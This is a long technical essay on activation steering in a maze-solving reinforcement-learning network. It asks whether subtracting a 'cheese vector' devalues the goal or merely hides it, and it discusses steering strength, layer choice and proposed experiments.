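Mini and colleagues used steering to make their maze-solving mouse ignore the cheese. They ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse on its starting square, once with the cheese and once without. They recorded the activations A in the layer that contains the eleven cheese-tracking channels, and took the difference:

c = A(maze, cheese, start) − A(maze, no cheese, start)

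This "cheese vector" has 32,768 numbers, one for each activation in the layer. They computed it once per maze and subtracted it at every square s that the mouse might occupy:

A′(maze, cheese, s) = A(maze, cheese, s) − c

On the starting square, the terms cancel and leave the activations for a maze without cheese, so the result there is guaranteed. Elsewhere they don't cancel exactly, because the mouse's move has changed the picture. They should come closest to cancelling when the mouse is far from the cheese, since each activation in this layer depends on only part of the picture.

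Mini and colleagues measured the effect at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The median probability of moving towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving towards the top-right corner rose substantially, while other moves, such as staying put or turning back, were about as likely as before. The probability of moving towards the cheese increased noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

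This is close to what a devaluation should look like. The mouse stopped choosing one target and headed for the other, from the first choice and without retraining. This behavior doesn't show whether the mouse was no longer drawn to the cheese or could no longer detect it.

Adding the cheese vector had no effect on the probability of the cheese move. The team had first thought that the vector might represent a general motivation to seek cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse more likely to seek cheese. The ceiling on probability explains only part of this result. The fall from 0.81 to 0.03 is about 4.9 in log-odds. An equally large rise would take a maze from 0.81 to 0.998, which is easy to miss on a plot, but it would take another from 0.20 to 0.97. The mouse often ignores cheese far from the corner, so some mazes had room for an increase.

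### Does the vector carry over to other mazes?

A cheese vector taken from one maze usually doesn't work in another. Mini and colleagues took the vector from the maze they call seed 0 and subtracted it in seed 3, where it had no effect. In seed 795, which has different walls but cheese in the same place, subtracting it made the mouse ignore the cheese. After trying such pairs, they concluded that a vector often transfers if the cheese is within about two tiles of its original position, horizontally and vertically.

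The layer's layout makes a limit of roughly this size unsurprising. Each channel covers a 25×25 maze with a 16×16 grid, so one cell spans about a tile and a half. If the cheese is much more than two tiles from where it was when the vector was computed, the subtraction misses the cells that respond to it and changes others instead. An experimenter therefore needs a new vector for each position of the cheese.

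The team also checked whether any disturbance of this size would make the mouse ignore the cheese. When they instead added random numbers about as large as the cheese vector's entries, the mouse's moves became somewhat incoherent, with no clear path to either target. With the cheese vector, the mouse could still find its way, so general disruption can't account for the vector's effect.

Random numbers are a harsh control, however, because they disturb the whole grid with a pattern the network never produces. A cheese vector from a maze with its cheese somewhere else is a fairer control because, like the original vector, it is a difference between two natural runs, and it differs mainly in the location it refers to. The failed transfer to seed 3 is therefore the more informative result, since a realistic edit for the wrong location did not change the mouse's behaviour. Both controls were shown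 only in individual mazes, and a stronger test would report them for the same 100 decision squares as the main result.

The method also worked on nearly all of the other fourteen networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The full set of fifteen had corner regions from 1×1 to 15×15. Before testing the others, Turner, who supervised the maze project, estimated an 80% chance that the method would visibly work on at least seven of them. The 1×1 network never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to remove. The 2×2 network rarely does, which made its result ambiguous. The effect was less clean in the 14×14 network, and Turner suspects that a smaller multiple of the vector would have worked better.

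### Zeroing one channel

Subtracting the cheese vector can change every channel in the layer. Zeroing channel 55, which Mini and colleagues found weakens cheese-seeking slightly, changes only 256 of the 32,768 activations, or less than 1%.

Zeroing is a mild edit in this channel. Values are normally around 0.6 at the cheese and −0.2 elsewhere, so zeroing removes the peak and slightly raises the background. The next part of the network begins by turning negative values into zero, so the background ends up the same along that route with or without the edit. A second route skips this step, so the change in background can still have an effect there.

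The mouse can still find the cheese using ten other channels in the layer that also track it, so the weak effect does not show that its choice depends only weakly on the cheese. Subtracting the full vector nearly abolished the mouse's preference for the cheese, but an experimenter who had tried only channel 55 might have concluded that the mouse was largely indifferent to it. The judgement that behaviour was otherwise unaffected rests on inspecting plots for dozens of mazes, and Mini and colleagues give no figures for the change at decision squares.

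### A vector for the top-right corner

In a second post, from March 2023, Turner looked for a vector that would affect the mouse's attraction to its other target, the top right of the maze. The idea came from Peli Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more strongly drawn there when it can reach the extreme corner, which walls often block. Turner opened a path to that corner, ran the network on the original and altered mazes with the mouse at the start and the cheese in the same place, and subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's.

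Adding this "top-right vector" sent the mouse to the corner in mazes where it had stopped short. In seed 0, for example, the mouse without the vector settles in a dead end well below the corner. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes, and there was none in seed 1.

Turner tried several strengths in seed 0:

| Multiple of the top-right vector | Behaviour in seed 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minor changes |
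| 1 | Strong attraction to the corner |
| 5 | In the right-hand column, the mouse goes up instead of down |
| 10 | Mostly sensible, with more upward moves in the right-hand column |
| 20 | Far more moves down or left, away from the corner |

At a strength of 20, the edit has the opposite of the intended effect. If Turner had tested only that strength, the vector would have appeared to repel the mouse from the corner.

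The top-right vector transfers between mazes more easily than the cheese vector. The vector from seed 0 worked in seed 2, and in seed 28 it acted as a general push up and then right. A vector from the tiny seed 1 maze led the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. This surprised the team because the two edits change the same layer and might have interfered with each other.

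Across 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that adding the top-right vector raised the probability of the move towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't lower that probability. They suggest that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner and that the vector raises it. That can't fully explain the result, because subtracting the vector should then have lowered the priority.

Turner did not explain either asymmetry, but both could arise if signals in later layers are limited, so that a vector has an effect only when it changes whether something appears to be present. Suppose a later unit can output only values from 0 to 1. Visible cheese gives it an input of 1. Adding the cheese vector raises the input to 2 but leaves the output at 1, whereas subtracting the vector lowers both to 0. An ordinary maze has no open path to the extreme corner, so the input for such a path is 0.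 Adding the path vector raises the output to 1, but subtracting it lowers the input to −1 and leaves the output at 0.

These experiments devalued the cheese but not the corner. The intact mouse may well go to the corner because of an internal representation of it, or it may have a habit of moving up and right. Making the corner more attractive doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a push up and to the right would also strengthen a habit.

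### Adding and removing are separate tests

Work on language models draws the same distinction. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, treat adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and deleting it as complementary evidence that it is necessary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the limits of both conclusions. Deleting a feature can show only that it was necessary under the conditions tested, because another feature might compensate elsewhere. Adding a feature may bypass the computation that normally produces it, so getting the behaviour this way doesn't show that the network ordinarily produces it this way.

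Devaluation calls for the removal test, because an added vector can drive a choice that the outcome never influenced before.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives a useful model for the removal test. It first found a direction that, when added, was enough to derail a language model's responses. It then deleted that direction while the model answered prompts that often derailed it even without the addition. It ran the experiment twice, fitting the direction on a different half of the data each time.

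| Derailed responses out of 50 | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction deleted | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction deleted | 19 | 23 |

Deleting the random direction changed the wording of 42 responses in the first run and 44 in the second, so the control edit did affect the model's output, but it left the rate of derailing almost unchanged. Nothing changed in any of the control runs by Arghal and colleagues, so those runs lack this evidence that the edit reached the output. The 9 and 5 derailed responses that remained suggest that the direction accounts for most, but not all, of the behaviour.

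### Why strong steering breaks down

Beyond some point, increasing the steering strength to get a larger effect makes the result harder to interpret. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured preference and utility as they steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Preference was the log-odds of a response that shows the target trait over a matched response that shows its opposite. Utility was the log-odds of giving either of these valid responses rather than something else. Near zero strength, preference changed linearly with strength while utility stayed close to its peak. With stronger steering, utility declined and the preference curve bent and flattened.

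Their explanation is that a network's activations normally occupy a limited region, and that later layers handle activations outside it badly. They multiply the effect of steering by a factor D(m) that shrinks as the strength m grows. In simplified form:

preference = k · m · D(m), with D(m) = 1 / (1 + m²/L)

Here k is the effect per unit of strength, and L sets how soon the decay begins. With k = 1 and L = 4, a strength of 1 gives a preference of 0.8, a strength of 2 gives 1.0, and a strength of 8 gives 0.47. Doubling or quadrupling the strength of an edit can therefore weaken its effect.

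The full version of this formula fitted the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. The close fit alone is modest support for the explanation, because the formula has nine adjustable constants and the curves are smooth. An experiment in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It used a second network to bring steered activations back towards their normal region, and this helped most when the steering was strong.

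Xu and colleagues fitted the decay separately for positive and negative steering, so a strength that is safe for adding a vector may not be safe for subtracting it. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that, for six personas in two language models, text became incoherent earlier and more abruptly when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. This is mildly encouraging for devaluation, which also works by suppression.

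Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the cost of steering mathematically for a simplified language model. For small α, the rise in its prediction error is proportional to α²:

increase in error ≈ K · α²

The constant K depends on the model and the vector. Halving a small strength cuts the damage to a quarter but the intended effect only by half, because that effect is roughly linear at first. They also proved that, in a standard language model, the output depends on the steering vector alone in the limit of large α. Such models rescale their activations before producing an output, so as α grows, the vector outweighs everything that came from the prompt. Tests on eleven models showed both the curved rise near zero and the plateau at high strength.

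An agent steered this hard would make the same choice in every situation. If that choice happened to lead away from the devalued outcome, the edit would look like a complete success.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

The best layer and strength vary too much to carry over from one experiment to another. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a steering vector's effect can change substantially with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. Experimenters therefore have to try several combinations, and the more they try, the more likely one is to look good by chance. Choosing the combination on one set of cases and reporting results on another guards against this. Wang and colleagues do so for added vectors, testing layers and strengths on validation prompts and applying the best combination to test prompts. Mini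 and colleagues had less need to, because subtracting the cheese vector with a coefficient of 1 worked about as well as any other strength they tried.

The sweep over layers should compare effects on behaviour. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that takes less compute, steering only at layers where the vector classifies the two kinds of input well. This can narrow the search but, like probe accuracy, it can also point to the wrong layer.

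Strength needs a common scale, because α = 1 means little without knowing the length of v and the usual size of the activations. One option is the ratio of the edit's length to the typical length of h:

relative strength = α‖v‖ / average ‖h‖

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also measures how many standard deviations the edited activation is from the average along the vector. In the two-activation example, half the activations have 7 along u and half have 2, so the average is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5. Subtracting c moves the activation from +1 to −1, which is an ordinary value for a maze without cheese. Deleting u moves it to −1.8, and subtracting 2c moves it to −3, which is well outside anything the layer produces.

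Vogels and colleagues turn this idea into a limit on α. They measure how far activations that show the target behaviour usually lie from their average, adjusting for the fact that some directions vary more than others. For each input, they then apply the largest α that keeps the edited activation within the distance that covers 95% of those activations. This method ranked ahead of a fixed strength on average across seven datasets and six language models. For a devaluation, the reference cases would be inputs without the outcome, and the limit would stop the edit from pushing activations far beyond their normal range when the outcome is absent.

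A limit on distance doesn't guarantee that the network still works, so the sweep also has to measure competence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that has the largest effect while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. The measure of quality should come from the task itself, because *Steering at the Source* found that standard tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict when steered text would become incoherent.

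In a maze, a suitable measure is how often the mouse makes the right move in corridors and at forks that don't involve the cheese. The experimenter would increase the edit's strength on a set of practice mazes until the probability of the cheese move stops falling or the mouse starts making more mistakes in corridors. They would then choose the weakest edit that achieves most of the drop in probability, and use the same layer and strength on new mazes and for the control edits.

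## Telling a devalued outcome from a hidden one

A rat that has eaten its fill of sugar still knows where the sugar is, but an edited network may no longer represent where its goal is. If an edit removes the information that there is cheese in the maze, the mouse will go past the cheese as it would an empty side corridor. The probability of the cheese move falls whether the edit devalues the cheese or hides it.

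The mouse's choice alone can't distinguish a devalued outcome from a hidden one, because an action's value depends on both the outcome's probability and its worth. With a single outcome, V(a) = P(o | a) · v(o). Suppose one path leads to the cheese with probability 0.9, the cheese is worth 10 and the corner is worth 4. The path's value is 9, so the mouse takes it. Cutting the cheese's worth to 1 lowers the path's value to 0.9, and so does cutting the probability to 0.09 while leaving the cheese's worth at 10. The mouse goes to the corner in both cases, but only the first edit devalues the cheese.

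The distinction matters because psychologists use devaluation to separate goal-directed control from habit, and hiding the outcome doesn't do that. Suppose training has taught the mouse to go left whenever there is cheese down the left branch. This is a habit because it doesn't depend on what the cheese is currently worth. The mouse will still stop going left for the cheese if the cheese disappears from view, just as a rat that presses a lever out of habit stops when someone takes the lever away. An edit that hides the cheese can show that the mouse was responding to the cheese and not following a fixed route, but the mouse may still have been acting out of habit.

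### What the subtraction leaves behind

Some algebra shows when subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese completely. For a given maze, write A(x, s) for the activations with the cheese at x and the mouse at square s, and A(∅, s) for the activations with no cheese. The cheese's contribution when the mouse is at s is

D(s) = A(x, s) − A(∅, s)

With s₀ as the starting square, the cheese vector is D(s₀). Subtracting it at any square s gives

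A′(x, s) = A(x, s) − D(s₀) = A(∅, s) + [D(s) − D(s₀)]

At the starting square, the bracketed term is zero, so the edited activations are exactly those for the maze without cheese. The network has no memory and its later layers depend only on these activations, so its move probabilities must also equal those for the maze without cheese. The edit therefore hides the cheese by construction, because later layers receive no information about it.

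At other squares the bracket may not be zero. It measures how much the cheese's contribution depends on the mouse's position. The cheese's and the mouse's contributions can interact because some steps in the network keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, and others set negative values to zero. If the cheese and the mouse each added a separate amount to every activation, the bracket would be zero everywhere.

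Suppose one activation is the larger of two signals. The cheese's signal is 3, and the mouse's signal is 2 when the mouse is nearby and 0 when it is at the start. With the mouse at the start, the activation is 3 with cheese and 0 without, so the cheese vector's entry for this activation is 3. When the mouse is nearby, the activation is still 3 with cheese, but it would be 2 without. Subtracting the vector gives 0 instead of 2, so the edit removes the mouse's signal as well as the cheese's.

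The subtraction can be exact only in part of the layer. Each cell in a channel responds to a limited window of the picture. If the cheese is outside that window, it contributes nothing to the cell, wherever the mouse is. If the cheese is inside the window but the mouse's starting and present squares are both outside it, the cheese contributes the same amount whichever of the two squares the mouse is on. The subtraction is exact in both cases.

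According to the blog post by Mini and colleagues, a single pixel in the top-left corner of the picture can influence 25 of the 256 cells in a channel, and a pixel in the middle can influence 100. So with cheese in the middle, roughly 156 cells in every channel exactly match those in the maze without cheese, wherever the mouse goes. Any mismatch is limited to the remaining cells that also respond to one of the mouse's two positions.

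An experimenter could remove the mismatch by recomputing the vector at every square and subtracting D(s) instead of D(s₀). The edited network would then behave everywhere as if there were no cheese. But this would have the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image, with more work, and would resemble devaluation even less than the original edit does.

### Comparing the edit with a maze that has no cheese

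Mini and colleagues compared the mouse's moves after the subtraction with the intact mouse's moves in the same maze without cheese. In the mazes for seeds 0 and 12, the moves were practically identical across the whole maze, including squares where the algebra doesn't guarantee a match. In seed 7 they differed. They conclude that hiding the cheese's location is an important approximation to what the vector does, but "not the whole story".

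We would expect the matches in seeds 0 and 12 if the edit hid the cheese, but devaluing the cheese could produce them too. A mouse that registered the cheese but had no interest in it would also move as though the maze were empty, because the cheese's location has no other use in these mazes. The comparison can separate the two explanations only where knowing about worthless cheese would change what the mouse does.

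The mismatch in seed 7 is equally ambiguous. The subtraction doesn't perfectly reproduce an empty maze. Later layers might still receive some information about the cheese, or the edit might have disturbed the mouse's own signal, as in the example above. A disturbance is plausible because the maze is only 5×5. The mouse is never more than four tiles from the cheese horizontally or vertically, and many cells respond to both. A larger maze leaves more room for their contributions to stay separate.

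The direction of the mismatch would help explain it. If the edited mouse still leans slightly towards the cheese, the subtraction probably removed too little of the cheese's signal. If it leans away, the subtraction may have removed too much, which could resemble aversion. Errors at squares where the cheese doesn't affect the right move would suggest general damage.

Three mazes are also too few to show how often the match holds. A simple measure would allow the same comparison at all 100 decision squares that Mini and colleagues used for their main result. Let p(a), p′(a) and q(a) be the probabilities of move a for the intact network with cheese, the edited network with cheese and the intact network without cheese. The distance between the last two is

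d(p′, q) = ½ Σ |p′(a) − q(a)|

The distance d is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Dividing d(p′, q) by d(p, q) gives the difference that remains after the edit as a fraction of the change that removing the real cheese makes. Suppose the probabilities of moving towards the cheese, towards the corner and anywhere else are 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04 for the intact network with cheese (p), 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 without cheese (q), and 0.03, 0.92 and 0.05 after the edit (p′). Then d(p, q) is 0.76 and d(p′, q) is 0.02, so the remaining difference is about 3% of the change made by removing the cheese. The ratio means little in mazes where removing the cheese barely changes the intact mouse's moves, so the experimenter should leave those mazes out.

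The vector's failure to transfer between mazes is better evidence for hiding. The vector works only when the cheese is within about two tiles of its original position. A sated rat turns down sugar wherever the sugar is, so an edit that lowered the cheese's value should still work when the cheese moves. Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one place, while adding it strengthens the signal that cheese is there. This would explain both the limited transfer and why adding the vector has no effect.

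Limited transfer doesn't completely rule out that the edit lowered the cheese's worth. A convolutional network could represent worth as a map, with high values wherever there is something to pursue, and subtracting a peak from that map would also work in only one place. This map would look the same as a map of the cheese's location, because cheese is the only object worth pursuing in these mazes. But hiding is still the simpler explanation of the results as a whole, and the only explanation at the starting square.

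### Blinding an agent in CoinRun

An earlier paper, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), studied a network that plays CoinRun, another Procgen game, in which a character runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin. Mini and colleagues describe how small, targeted edits blinded the agent to particular objects and demonstrably changed its behaviour. Hilton and colleagues used optimisation to find their edits, whereas the maze team designed theirs by hand.

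One of the objects was a buzzsaw. Turner first estimated a 70% chance that subtracting vectors would work at least as well as the buzzsaw edit, but lowered this to 40% on realising that the buzzsaw moves in the picture. A fixed vector that hides an object at one location won't hide it after it moves. Turner later raised the estimate to 60% because of other results.

The CoinRun result shows that an edit can remove one object from an agent's view and have a specific effect on its behaviour, so a specific effect in the maze is no evidence that the mouse still detects the cheese. Hazards raise the same ambiguity, because an agent would run into a buzzsaw whether it failed to detect it or detected it but had no tendency to avoid it.

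### Belief or motivation?

A reader questioned the label "motivation" for channel 55, thinking the channel at least as likely to encode a belief about where the cheese is. The reader argued that when the cheese moves, the change should be in the agent's model of where it is. Turner replied with a broad definition of motivation as whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to the cheese.

Turner added that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that are not themselves motivations. Someone inspecting these operations one at a time could object that each only records where the cheese is, and so would never find the motivation.

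The general point is sound, but the definition is too broad for a devaluation test. The early filters that detect yellow pixels also help draw the mouse to the cheese, so by this definition they are part of its motivation. Painting over the cheese in the picture would then be much the same as making the mouse lose interest in it. Animal psychologists need to distinguish the two, and they can do so without assuming that motivation is a single component. They only need to show that the rat has kept its information about the food while its tendency to pursue the food has changed.

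Turner's view is more plausible for this network because reaching the cheese always earned a reward of 10 during training. If an outcome's worth never changes, training can build it into the weights as a constant, and no activation has to represent it. The activations may then contain nothing for an experimenter to turn down, and information about location may be the only part of the cheese goal that varies from maze to maze.

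The mouse's behaviour complicates this, since it is much less likely to pursue cheese far from the top-right corner. Something in the network makes the mouse's tendency to pursue the cheese depend on the cheese's surroundings, which at least resembles the cheese varying in value. That dependence would be a better target for a devaluation edit than the cheese's location, but the experiments do not identify where the network computes it.

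Grietzer gave a different reason for calling the channels motivational. Each one seems to work like a perceptual gate, starting a computation that encourages the mouse to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. Some evidence supports this. When the team set one activation in channel 55 to a high value, the mouse often headed for the corresponding place in the maze. Channel 88 had a similar effect, but channel 42 seemed to work only in certain parts of the maze. Mini also used integrated gradients, which estimate how much each activation contributes to an output, and found signs that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently.

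If Grietzer is right, zeroing one channel should weaken cheese-seeking more in some kinds of maze than in others, and the kinds most affected should differ between channels. That would show that the goal has several parts, but not that any of them represents the cheese's worth. Zeroing a channel that only carries the cheese's location could have the same effect, because it would hide the cheese from one computation while others still received its location.

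The reader who raised the question accepted that motivation must break down into simpler parts, but objected that editing beliefs won't give reliable control of a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, an experimenter can't reliably work out which false belief will make it, for example, put red balls in a blue basket. The reader suggested that other parts of an agent might allow such control and that these would deserve to be called its values. Turner agreed that belief edits wouldn't scale to more capable agents, but was more interested in how training builds motivations than in controlling advanced agents.

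Even in the maze network, a devalued outcome is hard to tell from a hidden one, because the mouse's behaviour depends on more than where the cheese appears to be. One of the team estimated off the cuff that, in the largest mazes, edits could redirect the mouse to the top left 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. The mouse tends to ignore real cheese in the bottom right, so even a perfect edit to the cheese's apparent location would often fail there.

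A capable planner could also respond differently to hidden food than to devalued food. An animal that finds its food missing may search for it, whereas a sated animal has no reason to. An agent that has a memory, or that sees only part of its surroundings, might likewise explore after an edit that hides the food. The maze mouse sees the whole maze at once and has no memory, so it can't show this difference.

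### Does the effect stop where planning begins?

Another reader suggested a way to find where the network changes from perception to planning. Subtracting the cheese from the input picture would delete it, and the mouse would behave as if there were no cheese. The reader expected subtraction to have the same effect at later layers while the network was still mostly decoding the picture. The layer where subtraction stopped working would be where the network had started planning its moves.

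The algebra supports the first half of this argument. In the input image, the cheese contributes the same pixels wherever the mouse stands, so D(s) equals D(s₀) and the subtraction is exact. With each convolutional layer, the windows widen and the contributions of the cheese and the mouse can interact more, so a vector computed at the starting square should fit other squares less well in deeper layers.

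But the subtraction could stop working even if the network does no planning. Suppose the vector is computed and subtracted at the network's final output, and the only way out of the starting square is up. The mouse goes up with or without cheese, so the vector computed there is close to zero. At a later fork, the cheese might add 4 to the log-odds of going left, and subtracting the starting-square vector would leave that preference intact. A vector computed at the fork would remove it completely.

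The failure therefore shows that the cheese's contribution has come to depend on where the mouse is. This has to happen somewhere before the output in any network that solves the maze, because the right move depends on the mouse's position. It would happen whether the network planned or relied on a huge table of habits.

A sweep over layers would still show how far into the network the cheese's location stays separate from the choice of move. *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) looks for where the network makes that choice. It compares two mazes that differ by a single wall, which means the mouse should go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Parts of the network with the same activations in both mazes can't carry that distinction. The search led to channel 121, late in the network. An experimenter could subtract the cheese vector in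 the middle of the network and check whether channel 121 changes to the value it has in a maze without cheese.

Some networks have no particular layer where planning begins. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026) analyses a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The network applies the same layers repeatedly, carrying activations forward from one pass to the next. Its channels represent the direction in which a box at each location will go, and it builds a plan by extending these activations forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. The same layers hold the goal's location and the growing plan, so the timing of the edit matters as well as the layer. Removing a goal after the network has extended a path from it might leave part of the plan in place.

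### Experiments that would separate the two

The edited network should still be able to use the cheese's location for other purposes if the edit devalued the cheese, but not if it hid the cheese, so the most direct tests give the network another task that requires that location.

| Test | If the edit hides the cheese | If the edit lowers its worth |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the cheese's location from layers after the edit | The location is missing | The location is still there |
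| Use the cheese as a landmark for another target | The mouse can't find that target | The mouse finds it as before |
| Make the cheese something to avoid | The mouse walks into it | The mouse still goes around it |
| Move the cheese and keep the same edit | The edit stops working | The edit still works |

**Decoding the location.** The experimenter would train a probe to predict the cheese's coordinates from a layer after the edit in the intact network, then apply it to the same layer in the edited one. Earlier layers would not work because they still contain the cheese's location but can affect the choice only through the edited layer. At the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector leaves the same activations wherever the cheese was, so the experimenter can check the method by confirming that the probe fails in that case.

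Elsewhere the result is harder to interpret. A probe trained on the intact network may fail because the edit has shifted the activations, even if the cheese's location is still available to later layers. Retraining the probe on edited activations avoids this problem, but the new probe could detect the mismatch D(s) − D(s₀), which carries some information about the location even if the network doesn't use it. Decoding is therefore best used as a preliminary check before a test of behaviour.

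Training a new network to use the cheese as both a goal and a landmark could help tell a devalued outcome from a hidden one. In mazes with green walls, the reward would be at the cheese. In mazes with grey walls, it would be at an unmarked square on the opposite side from the cheese, with either side equally likely. The mouse would have to register the cheese's location in both kinds of maze but head for it only in the green ones. If an edit lowers the cheese's value, the mouse should stop pursuing it in green mazes and still find the reward in grey ones. If the edit hides the cheese, the mouse should pick the correct side in grey mazes only at chance.

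This test won't work on the existing maze network, because its training never rewarded using the cheese as a landmark. Mini and colleagues reasoned that if the mouse had used the cheese to locate the top right, editing one channel to put the cheese on the left while another put it on the right could have badly damaged its navigation. Instead, the mouse often went where the edit put the cheese.

Even if the grey mazes give a good result, the network might have learned separate pathways for the two kinds of maze, and the edit might hide the cheese only from the pathway for green ones. Grietzer's account of several gates makes this plausible. Decoding the cheese's location from activations that affect the choice in green mazes would help to rule this out.

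The experimenter could tell the two apart by making the cheese an obstacle. This would mean training the network with a signal that sometimes marks the cheese as harmful, in mazes with loops so that the mouse can go around it. If an edit lowers the cheese's worth, the mouse should still avoid harmful cheese, but if the edit hides the cheese, the mouse should take the shortest path even when harmful cheese is in the way. In a planner, the experimenter could also inspect the plans. The Sokoban network places negative values at obstacles, which spread backwards along a proposed path and remove its last few steps so that another path can emerge. If an edit hid an obstacle, the network should keep plans that run through it.

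**Building an edit that keeps the cheese in view.** The cheese vector compares a maze with cheese and a maze without, so it was always likely to capture the cheese's presence. A better comparison would keep the cheese in place and vary its worth. Suppose a network trains in mazes where gold walls mean that cheese earns 10 and grey walls mean that it earns nothing. For one maze, with the mouse at the start, the experimenter could compute

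w = [A(cheese, gold) − A(cheese, grey)] − [A(no cheese, gold) − A(no cheese, grey)]

The second bracket removes the ordinary effect of wall colour. Subtracting w from the activations for valuable cheese gives

A(cheese, gold) − w = A(cheese, grey) + [A(no cheese, gold) − A(no cheese, grey)]

This leaves the activations for worthless cheese plus the usual difference between gold and grey walls. The cheese is still present, so the edit targets its worth, just as the original vector targets its presence. In early layers, where the network has not yet combined wall colour with the cheese, w should be close to zero. The layer where w becomes large is a reasonable place to look for a representation of worth.

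The network might instead have learned two habits, one for gold walls and one for grey, without representing worth. To test this, the experimenter could compute w with the cheese in one part of the maze and subtract it when the cheese is somewhere else, then repeat the landmark test with the same edit. A language model may be a better subject, since its training covers outcomes of many different values, which makes it more useful to represent how favourable each one is.

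## Checking that the shift holds along the whole route

At the decision square, subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of heading for the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03, but this measures only one move per maze. An edit that merely pushed the mouse to the right would produce the same drop wherever the path to the corner leads right, and the mouse might then turn back or get stuck. If the edit changed which target the mouse pursues, the mouse's later moves should fit the new target too, including detours where a wall forces it to move away from the target for a while.

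### Which moves should change

Because the mazes have no loops, an experimenter can work out exactly which moves should change when the target changes. If a square lies on the path between two targets, A and B, the targets are in different directions, so the right move depends on which one the mouse is pursuing. From any other square, the routes to A and B both lead to that path first, so the first move is the same.

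An edit that makes the mouse go to the corner instead of the cheese should therefore change its moves only on the path between the two. Suppose a maze has 100 open squares and 18 of them are on this path, only one of which is the decision square. On the squares between the decision square and the cheese, the edited mouse should turn round and leave the branch it would normally have walked into. Its moves on the other 82 squares should stay the same. So should any move on the path that already led to the corner, which is common when the cheese is far away.

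Detours help to show whether an edit gives the network a new target or just pushes it in one direction. In one maze, Turner's top-right vector acted as a general push up and then right. This push gives the correct move from squares where the path to the corner starts up or right, but the wrong move from squares where it starts down or left, so the latter are worth scoring separately.

### Measuring a route

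The probability at the decision square is easy to compare across mazes, but it can't show what happens next. For that, Mini and colleagues draw action maps. They place the mouse on every open square in turn, run the network, and draw an arrow with these components:

x = π(right) − π(left)

y = π(up) − π(down)

Here π is the probability of a move from that square. Comparing the maps before and after an edit shows where the mouse's choices changed, including on squares it would rarely reach by itself. This works because the maze network has no memory, so its choice on a square doesn't depend on how the mouse got there. However, different move probabilities can produce the same arrow. For example, a mouse that always stays put and one that goes left or right with equal probability both have an arrow of length zero.

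To put a number on a whole route, Mini and colleagues use the normalised path probability. For a direct path of t moves, where the mouse has to make move aᵢ on square sᵢ, it is

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

The product is the probability that the mouse walks the path without a wasted move. Taking the t-th root gives a typical probability per move, so that long paths don't score badly just for being long.

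Take an invented path of four moves from the start to the corner, with two forks where the other branch leads towards the cheese:

| Move towards the corner | Intact | Edit changes the first fork | Edit changes both forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First fork | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Corridor | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Second fork | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.018 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
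| Normalised path probability | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

The mouse walks straight to the corner 73% of the time after one edit and 16% of the time after the other, even though the two edits work equally well at the first fork.

The normalised score can also make an edit look more effective than it is. Suppose that on a path of 20 moves, the mouse makes 19 with certainty but takes the wrong branch at one fork 95% of the time. The score is 0.05^(1/20), or 0.86, although the mouse nearly always goes wrong. The score can be too low as well. A mouse that makes the right move with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays put scores only 0.6, yet it always reaches the end eventually. It would help to also report the lowest probability on the path and how often the mouse reaches the end within a fixed number of moves.

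Mini and colleagues used the average change in move probabilities over all squares in their resampling experiments. That average is less suitable for this purpose because it dilutes large changes at a few forks. It also doesn't show the direction of a change or whether the changed squares form a route. The average is the same whether the changes lead to the corner, lead away from it, or are all in dead ends that the mouse never enters.

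### Moving the target with a single activation

Mini and colleagues used these measures to test whether they could send the mouse to a place they chose. They set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5 and let the rest of the network run as usual. To choose the activation, they scaled the channel's 16×16 grid to the maze's 25×25 grid and found the cell that matched the intended place.

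In several mazes, the mouse went to the place the edit targeted and ignored the real cheese. In others it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores cheese. A push in one direction can't explain the successes, because the same kind of edit, applied to different cells, sent the mouse to different places.

The edit uses a value of +5.5, roughly nine times the channel's usual peak of about 0.6 at real cheese. Mini and colleagues tuned this value by hand on a single maze. When they edited all eleven cheese-tracking channels together, a value of +1.0 in each was enough.

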